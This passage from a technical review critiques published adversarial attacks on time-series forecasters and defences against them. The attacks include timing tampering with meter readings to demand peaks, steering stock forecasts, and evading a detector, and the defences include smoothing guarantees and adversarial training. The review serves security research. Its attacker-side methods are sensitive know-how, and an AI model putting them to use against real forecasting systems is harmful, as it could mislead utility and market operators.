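Random changes did the most harm to the retrained models, and changes made with perfect foresight did almost none, the reverse of their ranking during the attack. Miermont and colleagues suggest that accurate attacks leave regular patterns, which a model can learn without losing accuracy on clean data, whereas random changes only add noise.

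A more specific explanation is the safety margin. If altered readings also serve as the values to forecast, a model trained on traffic that randomly jumps up or down by 0.2 has to reserve about 0.2 more to avoid violations. On clean data, that extra capacity is wasted and adds about 0.2 to the loss, close to the observed 0.25. For ε = 0.1, the same reasoning predicts 0.1, which matches the table exactly, but for ε = 0.05 it predicts more harm than the researchers found.

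Attacks designed for the current model do more harm to the next model, after retraining, when the attacker doesn't know the future. An attack designed specifically for retraining could presumably do more harm than random noise does.

### Forecasts pushed to a chosen value

A targeted attack, which steers the forecast towards something the attacker has chosen, doesn't need the true outcome. But some published versions use data the attacker wouldn't have yet.

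*Fre-CW* describes a search for a small change to the window that brings the forecast close to a target sequence. The search compares the forecast with the target value by value and also by frequency, the mix of slow and fast cycles in each sequence. The method does not require a target from the future, but the experiments used the true future sequence with 10 per cent of each value's size added. The attack also rewrites the entire look-back window. Both make it unsuitable for a live stream, although an attacker could easily avoid needing the true future by adding 10 per cent to the forecaster's own clean forecast instead.

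Using the true future also makes the results hard to interpret. On ETTh1, clean forecasts from PatchTST, a transformer, had a mean absolute distance of 0.405 from the truth and 0.420 from the target. The attack reduced the distance from the target to 0.340, compared with 0.357 for PGD. This is closer than the clean forecasts were to the truth, and since the target is close to the truth, the attack may well have made the forecasts more accurate. An attacker who tried to move the forecasts 10 per cent away from their clean values would have no forecasting errors to correct, so the reported distances are a poor guide to how well she would do.

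Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, avoids target sequences altogether. He attacks a stock-price forecaster called N-HiTS, which reads 100 days of prices and predicts the next 20. The attacker chooses only whether the forecast should rise, fall or stay flat. For a rising or falling forecast, the attack minimises

c · exp( −t · d · m )

where m is the slope of the forecast, t is +1 for up and −1 for down, and c and d are constants. One version measures the slope between the first and last predicted days, and another fits a straight line through all of them. Neither uses the true future prices.

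The first version doubled the average slope from 0.034 to 0.068 with a budget of 2 per cent of a stock's median price. The mean absolute error rose only from 2.15 to 2.26. BIM, which tries to maximise the error, raised it to 3.38 but left the slope at 0.035. An operator who monitors only forecast errors could therefore miss a successful attack on the trend.

The attack still uses later data. Luszczynski optimises 300 days of prices together, so the change to the price on day 50 can depend on the price on day 250. Each price changes by the same amount in every window, which satisfies the consistency rule of Su and colleagues, but a live attacker couldn't compute those changes in time. Luszczynski also measures the slope over 200 predicted days, averaging the overlapping 20-day forecasts for each day. An investor using the forecaster would see only a 20-day forecast, and the experiment doesn't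 measure how much the attack changed the slope of any single 20-day forecast.

| Targeted attack | Uses true outcomes | Uses later inputs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fre-CW* | To set the target in the experiments | No | The whole window |
| Luszczynski | No | Yes | Each price once, all planned together |
| Joe and colleagues, predictive | No | No | The newest reading |
| Chen and Zhu | No | No | The next value of the series |

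The last two attacks could run on a live stream. In the linear problem that Chen and Zhu solve, the attacker works out in advance a rule that gives the best change for any recent values she might see, so she only has to apply it as the data arrive. The rule sets her final change to zero, because no forecast she cares about comes after it.

By a standard result in control theory, random disturbances that average zero don't affect the best rule in problems of this kind. The attacker acts as if the series would follow its expected path. She ends up further from her target than someone who knew the disturbances in advance, but she couldn't have made better choices with the information she had. This result doesn't hold for deep networks, where the effect of a change depends on the values around it. To attack them, she has to simulate several possible futures and choose the change that works best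 on average, as Joe and colleagues do.

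## Choosing when to attack with a limited number of changes

An attacker on a meter's connection could alter every reading, but each altered reading gives the utility another chance to notice her. Suppose she decides to alter at most three of the next 720 hourly readings. This is in addition to the perturbation budget, which limits the size of each change. When a reading arrives, she can alter it or save the change for a better opportunity, which may not come.

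*Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why a real attacker would accept a limit on the number of attacks. Some defences store earlier inputs, so every extra attack raises the risk of detection, and computing an attack on every item may take too long.

A low attack rate can still affect most forecasts, because an altered reading stays in the look-back window for L steps. If L = 96 and the attacker alters readings at a random tenth of the time steps, the average window contains almost ten altered readings, and only about one window in 25,000 contains none.

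### What a saved change is worth

Let v(t) be the damage that a change would do now, and let V(t, k) be the total damage the attacker can expect from step t onwards with k changes left. She should attack now if

v(t) + V(t+1, k−1) > V(t+1, k)

Suppose the attacker has one change and three nights on which to use it. The damage on each night is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and she learns the figure only when the night comes. If she waits until the last night, she can expect 5. On the second night she should act only if the damage would be above 5, which gives her an average of 6.25 from that point. On the first night she should act only if the damage would be above 6.25, and the whole plan then averages 6.95. Always acting on the first night would average 5, and an attacker who knew all three figures in advance would average 7.5.

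She can do this calculation because she knows how likely each level of damage is. These probabilities can differ from night to night. As long as the nights are independent, she can always choose a threshold that gives her, on average, at least half the damage she could do with one change if she knew every night's damage in advance.

### Watching first, then choosing

An attacker who has just tapped the connection doesn't know how the damage from a change varies over time. If she can make only one change, she faces the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews n candidates one at a time, in random order. The employer can rank each candidate only against the earlier ones and has to hire or reject each one on the spot.

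*Secretary Problems with Non-Uniform Arrival Order* (Kesselheim, Kleinberg and Niazadeh, 2015) starts from the standard rule, in which an employer watches the first n/e of n candidates (about 37 per cent) without hiring anyone, then hires the first candidate who beats all the earlier ones. For a long list, this rule finds the best candidate with a probability of about 1/e, also about 37 per cent.

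To see why, suppose the employer watches the first r candidates. The best candidate is equally likely to be at any position i. If i is greater than r, the employer hires them unless someone earlier has already got the job. The job is still open if the best of the first i − 1 candidates was among the r watched, which has probability r/(i − 1). Adding this up over all positions gives

P = (r/n) · [ 1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/(n−1) ] ≈ −α ln α, where α = r/n

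This is highest at α = 1/e, where it equals 1/e. An attacker with 720 hourly readings ahead of her would watch for 265 hours, about eleven days, before being ready to act.

In the k-choice version, the employer makes k choices and wants the highest total value. Mladenovic and colleagues treat an attack on a stream as this problem, with the loss that an attack would cause as the value of each item. Their algorithm, VIRTUAL+, has four steps:

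1. Watch the first t items and list the k highest values.
2. Compare each later item with the lowest value on the list.
3. If the item's value is at least as high, attack it and put its value on the list in place of the lowest.
4. Stop after k attacks.

Suppose the attacker can make two changes in ten hours, and a change would do damage of 5, 9, 3, 7, 6, 8, 4, 10, 2 and 1 in those hours. She only watches for the first four hours, so her list is 9 and 7. She then skips the 6, attacks on the 8, skips the 4 and attacks on the 10. Her total damage is 18, out of a possible 19.

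Mladenovic and colleagues prove a lower limit on the algorithm's competitive ratio, which is its average damage over all possible orders of the items divided by the damage of a clairvoyant attacker who picks the best k. In long streams the ratio is at least 0.427 for two changes, 0.457 for three and 0.477 for four. These figures are better than those of the earlier algorithms with a single watching period. For two changes, the limit is the highest value of

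α · ( 3(1 − α) + 2α ln α )

where α is the share of the stream that the attacker watches. The best share is 38 per cent. The guarantee holds for any set of values, because all the randomness is in the order.

An attacker without the target model has to estimate the values with a surrogate. If each of the k truly best items has a probability of at least γ of also being among the k best by her estimates, the ratio of her total to the clairvoyant total is at least γ times what it would be with the true values. With three changes and γ = 0.6, she is guaranteed only 27 per cent of the clairvoyant total.

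### Tests on shuffled images

Mladenovic and colleagues tested the algorithm on image classifiers. They presented each test set in random order and gave the attacker a surrogate model but no queries to the target. The table shows the percentage of chosen attacks that fooled the target when the attacker was limited to 100. The hardened models were trained on adversarial examples.

| Images and attack | Random choice | VIRTUAL+ | Choice by true loss |
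|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), FGSM | 59.2 | 86.3 | 87.3 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 70.4 | 80.1 | 80.6 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs), FGSM | 66.3 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| CIFAR-10, hardened model, FGSM | 32.6 | 96.5 | 100 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), hardened model, FGSM | 2.1 | 42.2 | 55.0 |

Good timing helped FGSM, a weak attack, outperform PGD, a stronger one. On CIFAR-10, PGD fooled the target more often when the attacker chose images at random, but FGSM did so more often when the attacker chose them with VIRTUAL+. PGD produces high losses on the surrogate even for images that then fail to fool the target, so the surrogate's loss is a poor guide to which images to attack.

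With PGD on ordinary MNIST models and 1,000 attacks, choosing at random succeeded 67.9 per cent of the time and choosing by true loss only 49.6 per cent. This is hard to explain, because choosing by true loss should be close to the best possible method. The two figures may come from different pairs of models.

### Why a season breaks the rule

Unlike a shuffled test set, electricity demand doesn't arrive in random order. If the ten damage values from the earlier example rise from 1 to 10, the attacker watches 1 to 4, then uses her two changes at 5 and 6, for a total of 11 out of a possible 19. If the values fall from 10 to 1, no value after the fourth hour is high enough to enter her list, so she never attacks.

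Both problems can occur in data with a daily cycle. An attacker who starts watching at midnight sees only the quiet hours at first, so she uses up her changes on the morning rise, long before the evening peak. If she starts watching in time for the evening peak, she then makes no changes until another evening matches it.

The proof doesn't cover these cases. Kesselheim and colleagues note that no useful guarantee is possible when the items arrive in the worst order, but show that the order doesn't have to be perfectly random. For the one-choice problem, it is enough that any three items arrive in each of their six possible orders with probability not too far below one sixth. The classic rule's chance of success approaches 1/e as similar conditions hold more exactly for larger groups, and an earlier k-choice algorithm also keeps its guarantee under such conditions. Hourly demand doesn't meet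 even the three-item condition, because 3 a.m., 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. on Tuesday always arrive in that order.

An attacker who knows the cycle knows that a peak is coming, so she can go back to comparing the damage a change would do now with the value of saving it. She could also compare each hour with the same hour on earlier days. This removes most of the cycle, but it finds unusual hours, which may not be the most damaging.

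For images, Mladenovic and colleagues compute an item's value from its true label, which comes with the image. The corresponding value for a forecaster depends on an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

Because windows overlap, the damage from one change also depends on the others. Suppose an attacker wants the highest possible 6 p.m. forecast from the earlier forecaster, which has weights of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.1. Raising the 5 p.m. reading by 0.1 raises that forecast by 0.08. Lowering the 4 p.m. reading by 0.1 as well raises it by another 0.03, but she has to make that change an hour earlier. On its own, the 4 p.m. change lowers the 5 p.m. forecast, so a rule that scores each moment separately would never choose it.

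### Attacking when a score is high

A simpler approach is to compute a score at every step and attack when it passes a threshold. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) used this approach against programs that had learned to play Atari games. The score is the highest probability the program assigns to any move minus the lowest. In the table-tennis game Pong, the score is low while the ball is far away and high when the program must move its paddle at once. Averaged over five games, attacking at 25 per cent of the time steps reduced the program's reward as much as attacking at every step.

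Lin and colleagues found that figure by trying many thresholds, so an attacker who had to fix the threshold in advance might need more attacks. But they were right to measure the reward for the whole game, because attacks at unimportant moments then gained the attacker nothing.

INTARG, the online attack by Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues, applies a threshold to forecasting. The full procedure is as follows:

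1. Scale the data in the buffer and set aside the last quarter for calibration.
2. Train a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the window to pick out local patterns, to forecast one step ahead.
3. Train and calibrate a model that gives a range for the next value.
4. As each reading arrives, drop the oldest, then compute a new forecast and a new range. Call the width of the range W(t).
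5. For an attack rate of 10 per cent, perturb the input with a gradient attack if W(t) is at or above the 90th percentile of the last M widths. Otherwise, leave it alone.

The gradient attack is FGSM, BIM or NI-FGSM, a version of BIM with momentum that computes each gradient slightly ahead of its current position.

The threshold doesn't require the widths to arrive in random order, a known end to the stream, or an estimate of how useful a saved change would be. If the widths rise steadily all morning, each one is above nearly all the recent ones, so the attacker attacks at every step, and if they then fall all afternoon, she doesn't attack at all. The rate of 10 per cent is therefore only an average, and how well it holds depends on M, but the paper gives no value for M.

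### How the ranges work

The ranges come from the method in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019). For a 90 per cent range, one model learns the 5th percentile of the next value and another learns the 95th. They learn these percentiles because training penalises errors in one direction more than the other. For the 95th percentile, it penalises a forecast that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount.

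Ranges from neural networks often turn out too narrow, so a calibration step corrects them. For each calibration point with outcome y and range from q_lo to q_hi, the method computes

E = max( q_lo − y, y − q_hi )

The score is positive if the outcome fell outside the range and negative if it fell inside. With 99 calibration points and a target of 90 per cent, the method takes the 90th smallest score, Q, and moves both ends of every range outwards by Q. Romano and colleagues prove that the corrected range contains a new outcome at least 90 per cent of the time on average. The proof requires exchangeable data, meaning every order of the data points is equally likely, so trends and seasons undermine this guarantee too.

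Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues argue that calibration makes the width a more reliable signal for timing. But they compute the correction Q only once, from the initial buffer, so it adds 2Q to every width and also to the threshold, which is a percentile of those widths. The attack would therefore choose the same time steps without the correction.

### Errors on two power data sets

The first data set, Household, which Krishan and colleagues used, has 2,075,259 readings taken a minute apart in a single home, with nine features. The second, from the Pecan Street database, has about 500,000 minute-by-minute readings for each of 25 houses in and around Austin, Texas, with 79 features. Its results are averages over the houses. The table gives the RMSE at the attacked time steps for INTARG and for the baseline attack of Krishan and colleagues, which ignores timing. The ratios are calculated from the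 published errors.

| Attack | ε | Household: INTARG | Baseline | Ratio | Pecan Street: INTARG | Baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.05 | 0.253 | 0.117 | 2.16 | 0.230 | 0.098 | 2.35 |
| FGSM | 0.10 | 0.288 | 0.174 | 1.66 | 0.245 | 0.130 | 1.88 |
| FGSM | 0.15 | 0.297 | 0.237 | 1.25 | 0.257 | 0.161 | 1.60 |
| BIM | 0.05 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 2.17 | 0.241 | 0.100 | 2.41 |
| BIM | 0.10 | 0.289 | 0.203 | 1.42 | 0.268 | 0.140 | 1.91 |
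| BIM | 0.15 | 0.310 | 0.287 | 1.08 | 0.289 | 0.177 | 1.63 |
| NI-FGSM | 0.05 | 0.295 | 0.262 | 1.13 | 0.242 | 0.104 | 2.33 |
| NI-FGSM | 0.10 | 0.353 | 0.306 | 1.15 | 0.269 | 0.141 | 1.91 |
| NI-FGSM | 0.15 | 0.393 | 0.348 | 1.13 | 0.290 | 0.179 | 1.62 |

The headline figures are the largest ratios, 2.17 for Household and 2.42 for Pecan Street (2.41 when calculated from the rounded errors). The abstract says that the attack can increase the prediction error by up to 2.42 times. This is relative to the other attack, although the wording sounds like a comparison with forecasts on clean data. The advantage shrinks as the changes get larger, and it is only 8 per cent with BIM on Household at ε = 0.15.

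The Household baseline raises another doubt. At ε = 0.05, its errors are 0.117 for FGSM and 0.129 for BIM. Krishan and colleagues had reported the same figures at that budget, but for an LSTM forecasting daily averages. The baseline's BIM and NI-FGSM errors are almost equal on Pecan Street, as expected of such similar methods, but on Household at ε = 0.05, the error for NI-FGSM, which Krishan and colleagues did not test, is twice the BIM error.

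The simplest explanation is that Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues copied the FGSM and BIM figures from the earlier paper and ran NI-FGSM themselves. This may be wrong, because they say both attacks ran under the same conditions. If it is right, the ratio of 2.17 comes from two different forecasting problems, and on Household only the NI-FGSM results are comparable, with an advantage of 13 to 15 per cent.

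### A wide range means doubt

The attack by Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues acts on the widest tenth of the forecaster's predicted ranges, which is when the forecaster is least certain. They say that it targets moments when the forecaster is confident, and they write that "larger widths indicate higher confidence", but a wider range means less confidence. A forecaster that expects demand between 0.2 and 0.8 is less sure than one that expects it between 0.45 and 0.55. Romano and colleagues treat the length of a range as a measure of uncertainty. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues also call the width an uncertainty measure elsewhere in their paper, and explain that ranges widen in volatile periods.

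The method still runs as described, but this changes what the results mean. Forecasts with wide ranges tend to have large errors even without an attack. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues compute the RMSE only over the attacked steps and don't report the clean error on those steps, so readers can't tell how much of the error the attack caused.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the attacker alters 10 per cent of the time steps, and the RMSE is 0.28 on those steps and 0.10 on the rest. Over the whole stream it is

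√( 0.1 × 0.28² + 0.9 × 0.10² ) ≈ 0.130

| Clean error on the selected steps | Whole stream before the attack | Whole stream after it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.130 | 30% |
| 0.22 | 0.118 | 0.130 | 10% |

Both rows would give the same published score, 0.28. In the second row, an attacker who chose the same steps but changed nothing would score 0.22, more than twice the error on the other steps.

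The Pecan Street results suggest that something like the second case happened. With BIM, the error on the selected steps was 0.241 at ε = 0.05 and 0.268 at ε = 0.10. Extending a straight line through these points back to ε = 0 gives a clean error of about 0.21, and the other two attacks give almost the same figure. The same calculation for the baseline gives between 0.06 and 0.07. These are rough estimates, because the error may not grow linearly with ε. If they are roughly right, the selected steps had about three times the baseline's error before any attack. This would also explain why the ratio falls as ε rises, since the initial difference matters less as both attacks add more error.

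### When timing by width could work

An attacker still has good reason to choose uncertain moments, when errors are large, because the same change then adds more squared error. Shifting a forecast 0.03 further from the true outcome adds 0.0129 to the squared error if the forecast was already wrong by 0.2, but only 0.0039, less than a third as much, if it was wrong by 0.05.

The published results are consistent with a small gain of this kind. On Pecan Street, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.15 with BIM added roughly 0.025 to the squared error on the selected steps, compared with 0.021 on the baseline's steps.

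However, the attacker gets this gain only if she knows the sign of the coming error. If she guesses at random, the expected increase is 0.0009 at both moments. Attacking when the forecast range is wide then gains her nothing unless the forecast also responds more strongly to changes at those moments. A wide range means the outcome is hard to predict, so she would be choosing the steps where the error's sign is probably hardest to guess.

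Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues don't say what they used for the unknown outcome. If they took the true value from the recorded data, their white-box attacker knew the direction every time, and a live attacker would gain less from the same timing.

They also don't say whether an altered reading stays in the buffer. On a real stream it would, and it would distort later forecasts at steps the attacker left alone. Scoring only the attacked steps misses that damage, so the published errors could understate the harm as well as overstate it. Altered readings would also feed into later ranges. If they widened those ranges, one attack could trigger the next.

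### The detector scores

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues also claim that selective attacks are harder to detect. They tested this with a detector by Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how quickly the number of neighbouring data points grows with distance from a given point. On a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours, and on a flat surface it quadruples it. The estimate uses the distances r₁ to r_m from the point to its m nearest neighbours:

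LID = −1 / [ (1/m) · Σ ln( rᵢ / r_m ) ]

Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an estimate of 1.4, while neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. Normal data tend to lie close to a surface with few dimensions. An adversarial change usually moves an input slightly off that surface, so its neighbours are all at similar distances and its estimate is high. Ma and colleagues compute the estimate at several layers of a network and train a classifier to separate adversarial inputs from normal and noisy ones.

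The next table gives the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A lower score is better for the attacker.

| Attack | ε | Household: INTARG | Baseline | Pecan Street: INTARG | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.05 | 0.165 | 0.369 | 0.226 | 0.279 |
| FGSM | 0.10 | 0.215 | 0.338 | 0.228 | 0.362 |
| FGSM | 0.15 | 0.172 | 0.274 | 0.197 | 0.420 |
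| BIM | 0.05 | 0.248 | 0.434 | 0.232 | 0.261 |
| BIM | 0.10 | 0.217 | 0.407 | 0.261 | 0.312 |
| BIM | 0.15 | 0.209 | 0.556 | 0.266 | 0.329 |
| NI-FGSM | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.581 | 0.231 | 0.244 |
| NI-FGSM | 0.10 | 0.036 | 0.591 | 0.244 | 0.300 |
| NI-FGSM | 0.15 | 0.101 | 0.596 | 0.252 | 0.329 |

The selective attack has the lower F1 score in every row, though the gap is small on Pecan Street at ε = 0.05. But F1 depends on how common attacks are. A detector that catches 70 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 20 per cent of clean inputs has an F1 score of 0.74 if half the inputs are adversarial and 0.40 if a tenth are. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues say both that the baseline attacks every time step and that they matched the two attack rates. The scores are comparable only if the rates were the same in the detection test.

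Many of the detection scores for the selective attack are also close to useless in absolute terms. With a tenth of the steps under attack, a detector that raised an alarm at every step would score 0.18. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues attribute the low scores to false alarms and say the detector still catches a large share of the attacks. That could explain the 0.165 for FGSM but not the 0.018 for NI-FGSM, because at an attack rate of 10 per cent a score that low means the detector missed at least nine attacks in ten.

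A weak detector would give low scores even to an attack that was easy to spot by other means. Ma and colleagues built their detector for image classifiers and presented it as a proof of concept. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) reports that the detector performs poorly when the attacks it is trained on vary in strength, and that it can fail on adversarial examples made with a different model. An operator of a forecaster would more likely compare each reading with its neighbours or with readings from the same hour on past days. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues didn't test their attack against such checks.

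### What survives

The timing rule itself works on a live stream because it uses only the widths seen so far. It adapts as conditions change and, according to Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues, keeps the attacks to fewer than 10 per cent of the time steps. Many of the attacks in the 10,000 Household readings they plot fall at peaks in demand, when a bad forecast is likely to cost the operator most. The forecasts at the attacked steps were also poor, with an RMSE between 0.23 and 0.39 on data scaled from 0 to 1.

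The results don't show that choosing steps by width does more harm than choosing them at random. Testing this would require the clean error on the same steps, a baseline that attacks the same number of random steps on the same forecaster, and the error over the whole stream for both attacks.

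## Defences that fit a stream

The usual robustness guarantees set the same limit on changes to every input and treat inputs as unrelated, so they don't fit an attacker who saves her changes for the evening peak. In *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023) prove a guarantee that covers this kind of attack. It applies to any model that reads a fixed number of recent inputs, and it doesn't weaken as the stream gets longer.

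### Noise on every reading

The operator adds random noise to each input once and runs the model on the noisy inputs. A score between 0 and 1 measures the model's performance at each step. The guarantee limits how far an attack can reduce the average score over the stream:

average score without attack − average score under attack ≤ w · ψ(ε)

Here w is the length of the look-back window, and ε is the average change per input, not a cap on each one, so the attacker can leave most readings alone and change a few by a lot. The function ψ bounds the total variation between the noisy versions of an original and an altered input, which is the largest difference in probability that the change can make to any event. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ,

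ψ(ε) = erf( ε / (2√2 · σ) )

where erf is the Gauss error function, which rises from 0 to 1.

The proof replaces a window's original inputs with the altered ones, one at a time. Each swap changes the distribution of one noisy input, and the expected value of a score between 0 and 1 can change by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. The window's expected score therefore falls by at most the sum of ψ over its w changes. Each input appears in at most w windows, so the sum over the whole stream counts each change at most w times. Because ψ rises more slowly as changes grow, dividing the budget evenly gives the highest total, so the bound w · ψ(ε) holds however the attacker divides it.

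If the average change is a tenth of σ, ψ is about 0.04.

| Window length | Limit on lost score, average change of 0.1σ | Limit if no change exceeds 0.1σ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 96 | 3.83 (no information) | 0.38 |

For a window of 96 values, the guarantee rules nothing out, because a score can't fall by more than 1 anyway. Lowering the limit to 0.1 for that window would require noise about 380 times as large as the average change.

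The last column, which is not from Kumar and colleagues, applies the same Gaussian formula to the whole window at once, for an attacker who can change each value only by a limited amount. Changing w values by 0.1σ each moves the window a straight-line distance of 0.1σ·√w, so the limit grows roughly with the square root of w. An operator who can rule out large single changes, for example by checking the range of the readings, gets a much tighter limit from the same noise.

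The guarantee relies on the attacker's budget and the model's short memory, not on her inability to change past data. Kumar and colleagues allow an attacker who knows the model and can revise earlier changes. They prove the same limit for one who alters every window separately, with ε averaged over all the altered copies. A real online attacker probably does much less harm than the limit allows. However, the proof assumes that the attacker chooses her changes before the noise is drawn, so it doesn't obviously cover one who adjusts each change after seeing the noisy forecasts.

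The attacker's best response is to concentrate the damage on a few hours. An average loss of 0.08 over 720 hours is enough to ruin 57 forecasts completely, which is more than the 30 evening peaks in a month.

The noise can also distort forecasts more than the attack does. For the forecaster with weights of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.1, an attacker who changes every reading by 0.1 can move a forecast by at most 0.12. Noise ten times as large as those changes moves it by a root mean square of 0.86, so this operator would be better off with no defence.

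*Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certified robustness and real security, explains that conventional smoothing reduces that drawback by averaging the model's output over many noisy copies of each input. Kumar and colleagues put the usual number at about a million copies, which is too many for fast streams, and use only one. Averaging wouldn't help a linear forecaster anyway, because the noise cancels out and leaves the original forecaster with the same weaknesses.

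### Speech, movement and forecasts

Kumar and colleagues tested the guarantee on two classification tasks, both with w = 2. The first was to detect spoken digits in recordings stitched together with background noise, using inputs of a quarter of a second, or 4,000 values. The second was to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from five-second blocks of motion-sensor data. The noise added to this data had a standard deviation of 4 to 10, while the data itself was scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The noise must be this large because ε measures the change to a whole block of 1,500 values.

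The attacker works through the stream in order and can alter only the newest block. She looks for the smallest change that causes a wrong answer, and makes it if the average size of her changes stays within the limit. The noisy models always scored above the guaranteed level, and shorter windows gave stronger guarantees. Attacks that rewrote each window did significantly more damage, although the guarantee is the same for both kinds of attack.

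The attack runs step by step, but on recorded data. Published defences don't seem to have been tested in conditions any closer to live use. Searches for forecasting defences from 2025 and 2026 found only experiments on recorded data, none in which an attacker altered a running forecaster's input while its operator tried to stop the attack.

To apply the guarantee to forecasts, an operator has to turn errors into scores. The simplest way is a tolerance, which gives a forecast 1 if it is within 5 units of the outcome and 0 otherwise. If the noisy forecaster meets the tolerance 95 per cent of the time without an attack, then under attack at a change-to-noise ratio of 0.1 it meets it at least 87 per cent of the time with w = 2, and at least 55 per cent with w = 10. A graded score keeps more information. If the score falls steadily from 1 for a perfect forecast to 0 for an error of 20 units or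 more, a drop of 0.08 in the average score means the average error, counting anything above 20 as 20, rises by at most 1.6 units. Squared error has no upper limit, so the guarantee can't cover it directly.

### Guarantees on the forecast itself

An earlier guarantee doesn't need a score. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022; published in 2023), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, smooth a model that forecasts several series together and gives a probability distribution for each. They limit how far an attack can move any cumulative probability, such as the chance that demand stays below 100:

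largest change in probability ≤ (√d / σ) · ‖δ‖

Here d is the number of series, and ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean norm of all the changes together. With the ten series used in the experiments, changing ten readings by 0.1σ each makes the right-hand side exactly 1, so the bound sets no limit. The proof also assumes noise of the same size on every value, but the experiments used noise proportional to each value, so a reading of zero gets no noise and therefore no protection.

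More recent work certifies numerical outputs directly. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) averages a model's output over Gaussian noise and bounds how far an attack can move that average. The bound is centred on the model's prediction, so an operator could attach it to a forecast without waiting for the outcome. But it applies to one input vector at a time, so it doesn't cover an attacker who divides a budget between overlapping windows.

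### Training on changes a stream can carry

In adversarial training, the operator attacks its own training data and trains the model on the altered inputs paired with the correct outcomes. Using the correct outcomes matters, as Miermont and colleagues found that retraining on altered readings could make their mobile-network forecasters worse. Krishan and colleagues combined adversarial training with a method that hardens the network's weights layer by layer. They report that error fell by 72.41 per cent for household power and 94.81 per cent for hard disks, but their study includes only the FGSM and BIM attacks, so it doesn't show how the hardened models perform against others.

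Liu, Park and colleagues also train the attacker, a second network that reads the window and produces random changes to a few series. Training alternates between the two networks, so the attacker learns to do more damage and the forecaster learns to withstand it. In the test attack, the attacker alters only series related to the one being forecast, as someone might trade in other shares to distort a forecast of one share price. These results are for electricity demand against the random version of the attack, measured by weighted quantile loss, which scores the whole predicted distribution. Lower is better.

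| Other series altered, on average | No defence | Smoothing | Trained against an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.291 | 0.224 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 0.436 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| 5 | 0.914 | 0.928 | 0.527 |
| 9 | 1.032 | 0.892 | 0.647 |

Both defences improved the clean forecasts, but both did worse than no defence against an attack on a single series. Training clearly helped only when the attacker altered many series. It worked better on road traffic. Under the other version of the attack, which chooses its series by a fixed rule, the loss rose from 0.184 to 0.197 with training and from 0.228 to 0.464 without a defence.

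These attacks rewrite the whole window, so a forecaster trained against them learns to resist many changes that a tampered meter could not make. Training for a stream would instead change each reading in a continuous stretch of data once, using only what had already arrived, and then cut the stretch into training windows. The attacking network of Liu, Park and colleagues needs no future values once it is trained. Restricting its changes to the newest reading would make it an online attacker, but no one seems to have published a test of this.

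The choice of attacker to train against can affect how quickly a forecaster follows real trends, as a linear example shows. If demand is steady at 100, a linear forecaster with no constant term predicts 100 only if its weights add up to 1. With weights of 1.5 and −0.5, an attacker who rewrites each window can raise every forecast by 2ε, while one who changes each reading once can raise the long-run average by only ε. Training against the first attacker might move the weights to 0.5 and 0.5, which reduces that attacker's effect to ε. The new weights also limit an attacker who concentrates changes on a single forecast, but they make the forecaster slower to follow real trends.

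A forecaster that follows a real rise in demand will also follow a fake one, such as when an attacker raises every reading by ε. No training can remove this response without making the forecasts worse, so an informed attacker will change the readings slowly and evenly.

Attackers can also act before training. *TimeGuard* (2026) presents a training method that protects forecasters against backdoors, which are patterns planted in the training data so that the attacker can later trigger a false forecast. The paper tests the method on recorded data, including road traffic, with eight types of model. The method doesn't address attackers who plant nothing in the training data and act only after training.

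### An attacker limited by the alarm

Anand and Pappas train the forecaster on attacks that don't set off the detector's alarm. They assume the attacker knows the forecaster, the detector and its threshold, and is limited only by the need to avoid the alarm. Their forecaster, Spacetime, is a state-space model, which uses linear equations to carry a running summary through its window. They first train it on clean data. They then take 1,000 windows (3 per cent of the data), alter each by gradient steps that raise the forecast error, stop when the next step would set off the alarm, and continue training on the altered windows.

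Two alarms were tested on the electricity data. The first uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a window and tries to rebuild it, and sounds when the rebuilt window differs too much from the original. It gave four or five false alarms a month. The second sounds when the forecast error is too large, and it gave two or three false alarms a year. A model trained against attacks with an ordinary cap on their size served as a comparison.

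| Attacker limited by | Error without attack | Error under attack | Size of attack | Error ÷ size | Added error ÷ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder alarm | 46.4 | 224.9 | 634 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Error alarm | 46.2 | 107.9 | 236 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Cap on the changes | 46.4 | 153.9 | 397 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

Anand and Pappas divide the error by the size of the attack and conclude that training with the autoencoder alarm gives the most robust model, about 10 per cent better than the cap. But that ratio includes an error of about 46 units that the forecaster makes even without an attack, which raises the ratio most when the attack is smallest. The last column, calculated from the same figures, leaves that error out, and the differences nearly vanish and the order reverses. An operator also has to deal with the error itself, not the ratio, and the autoencoder alarm let through the largest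 error.

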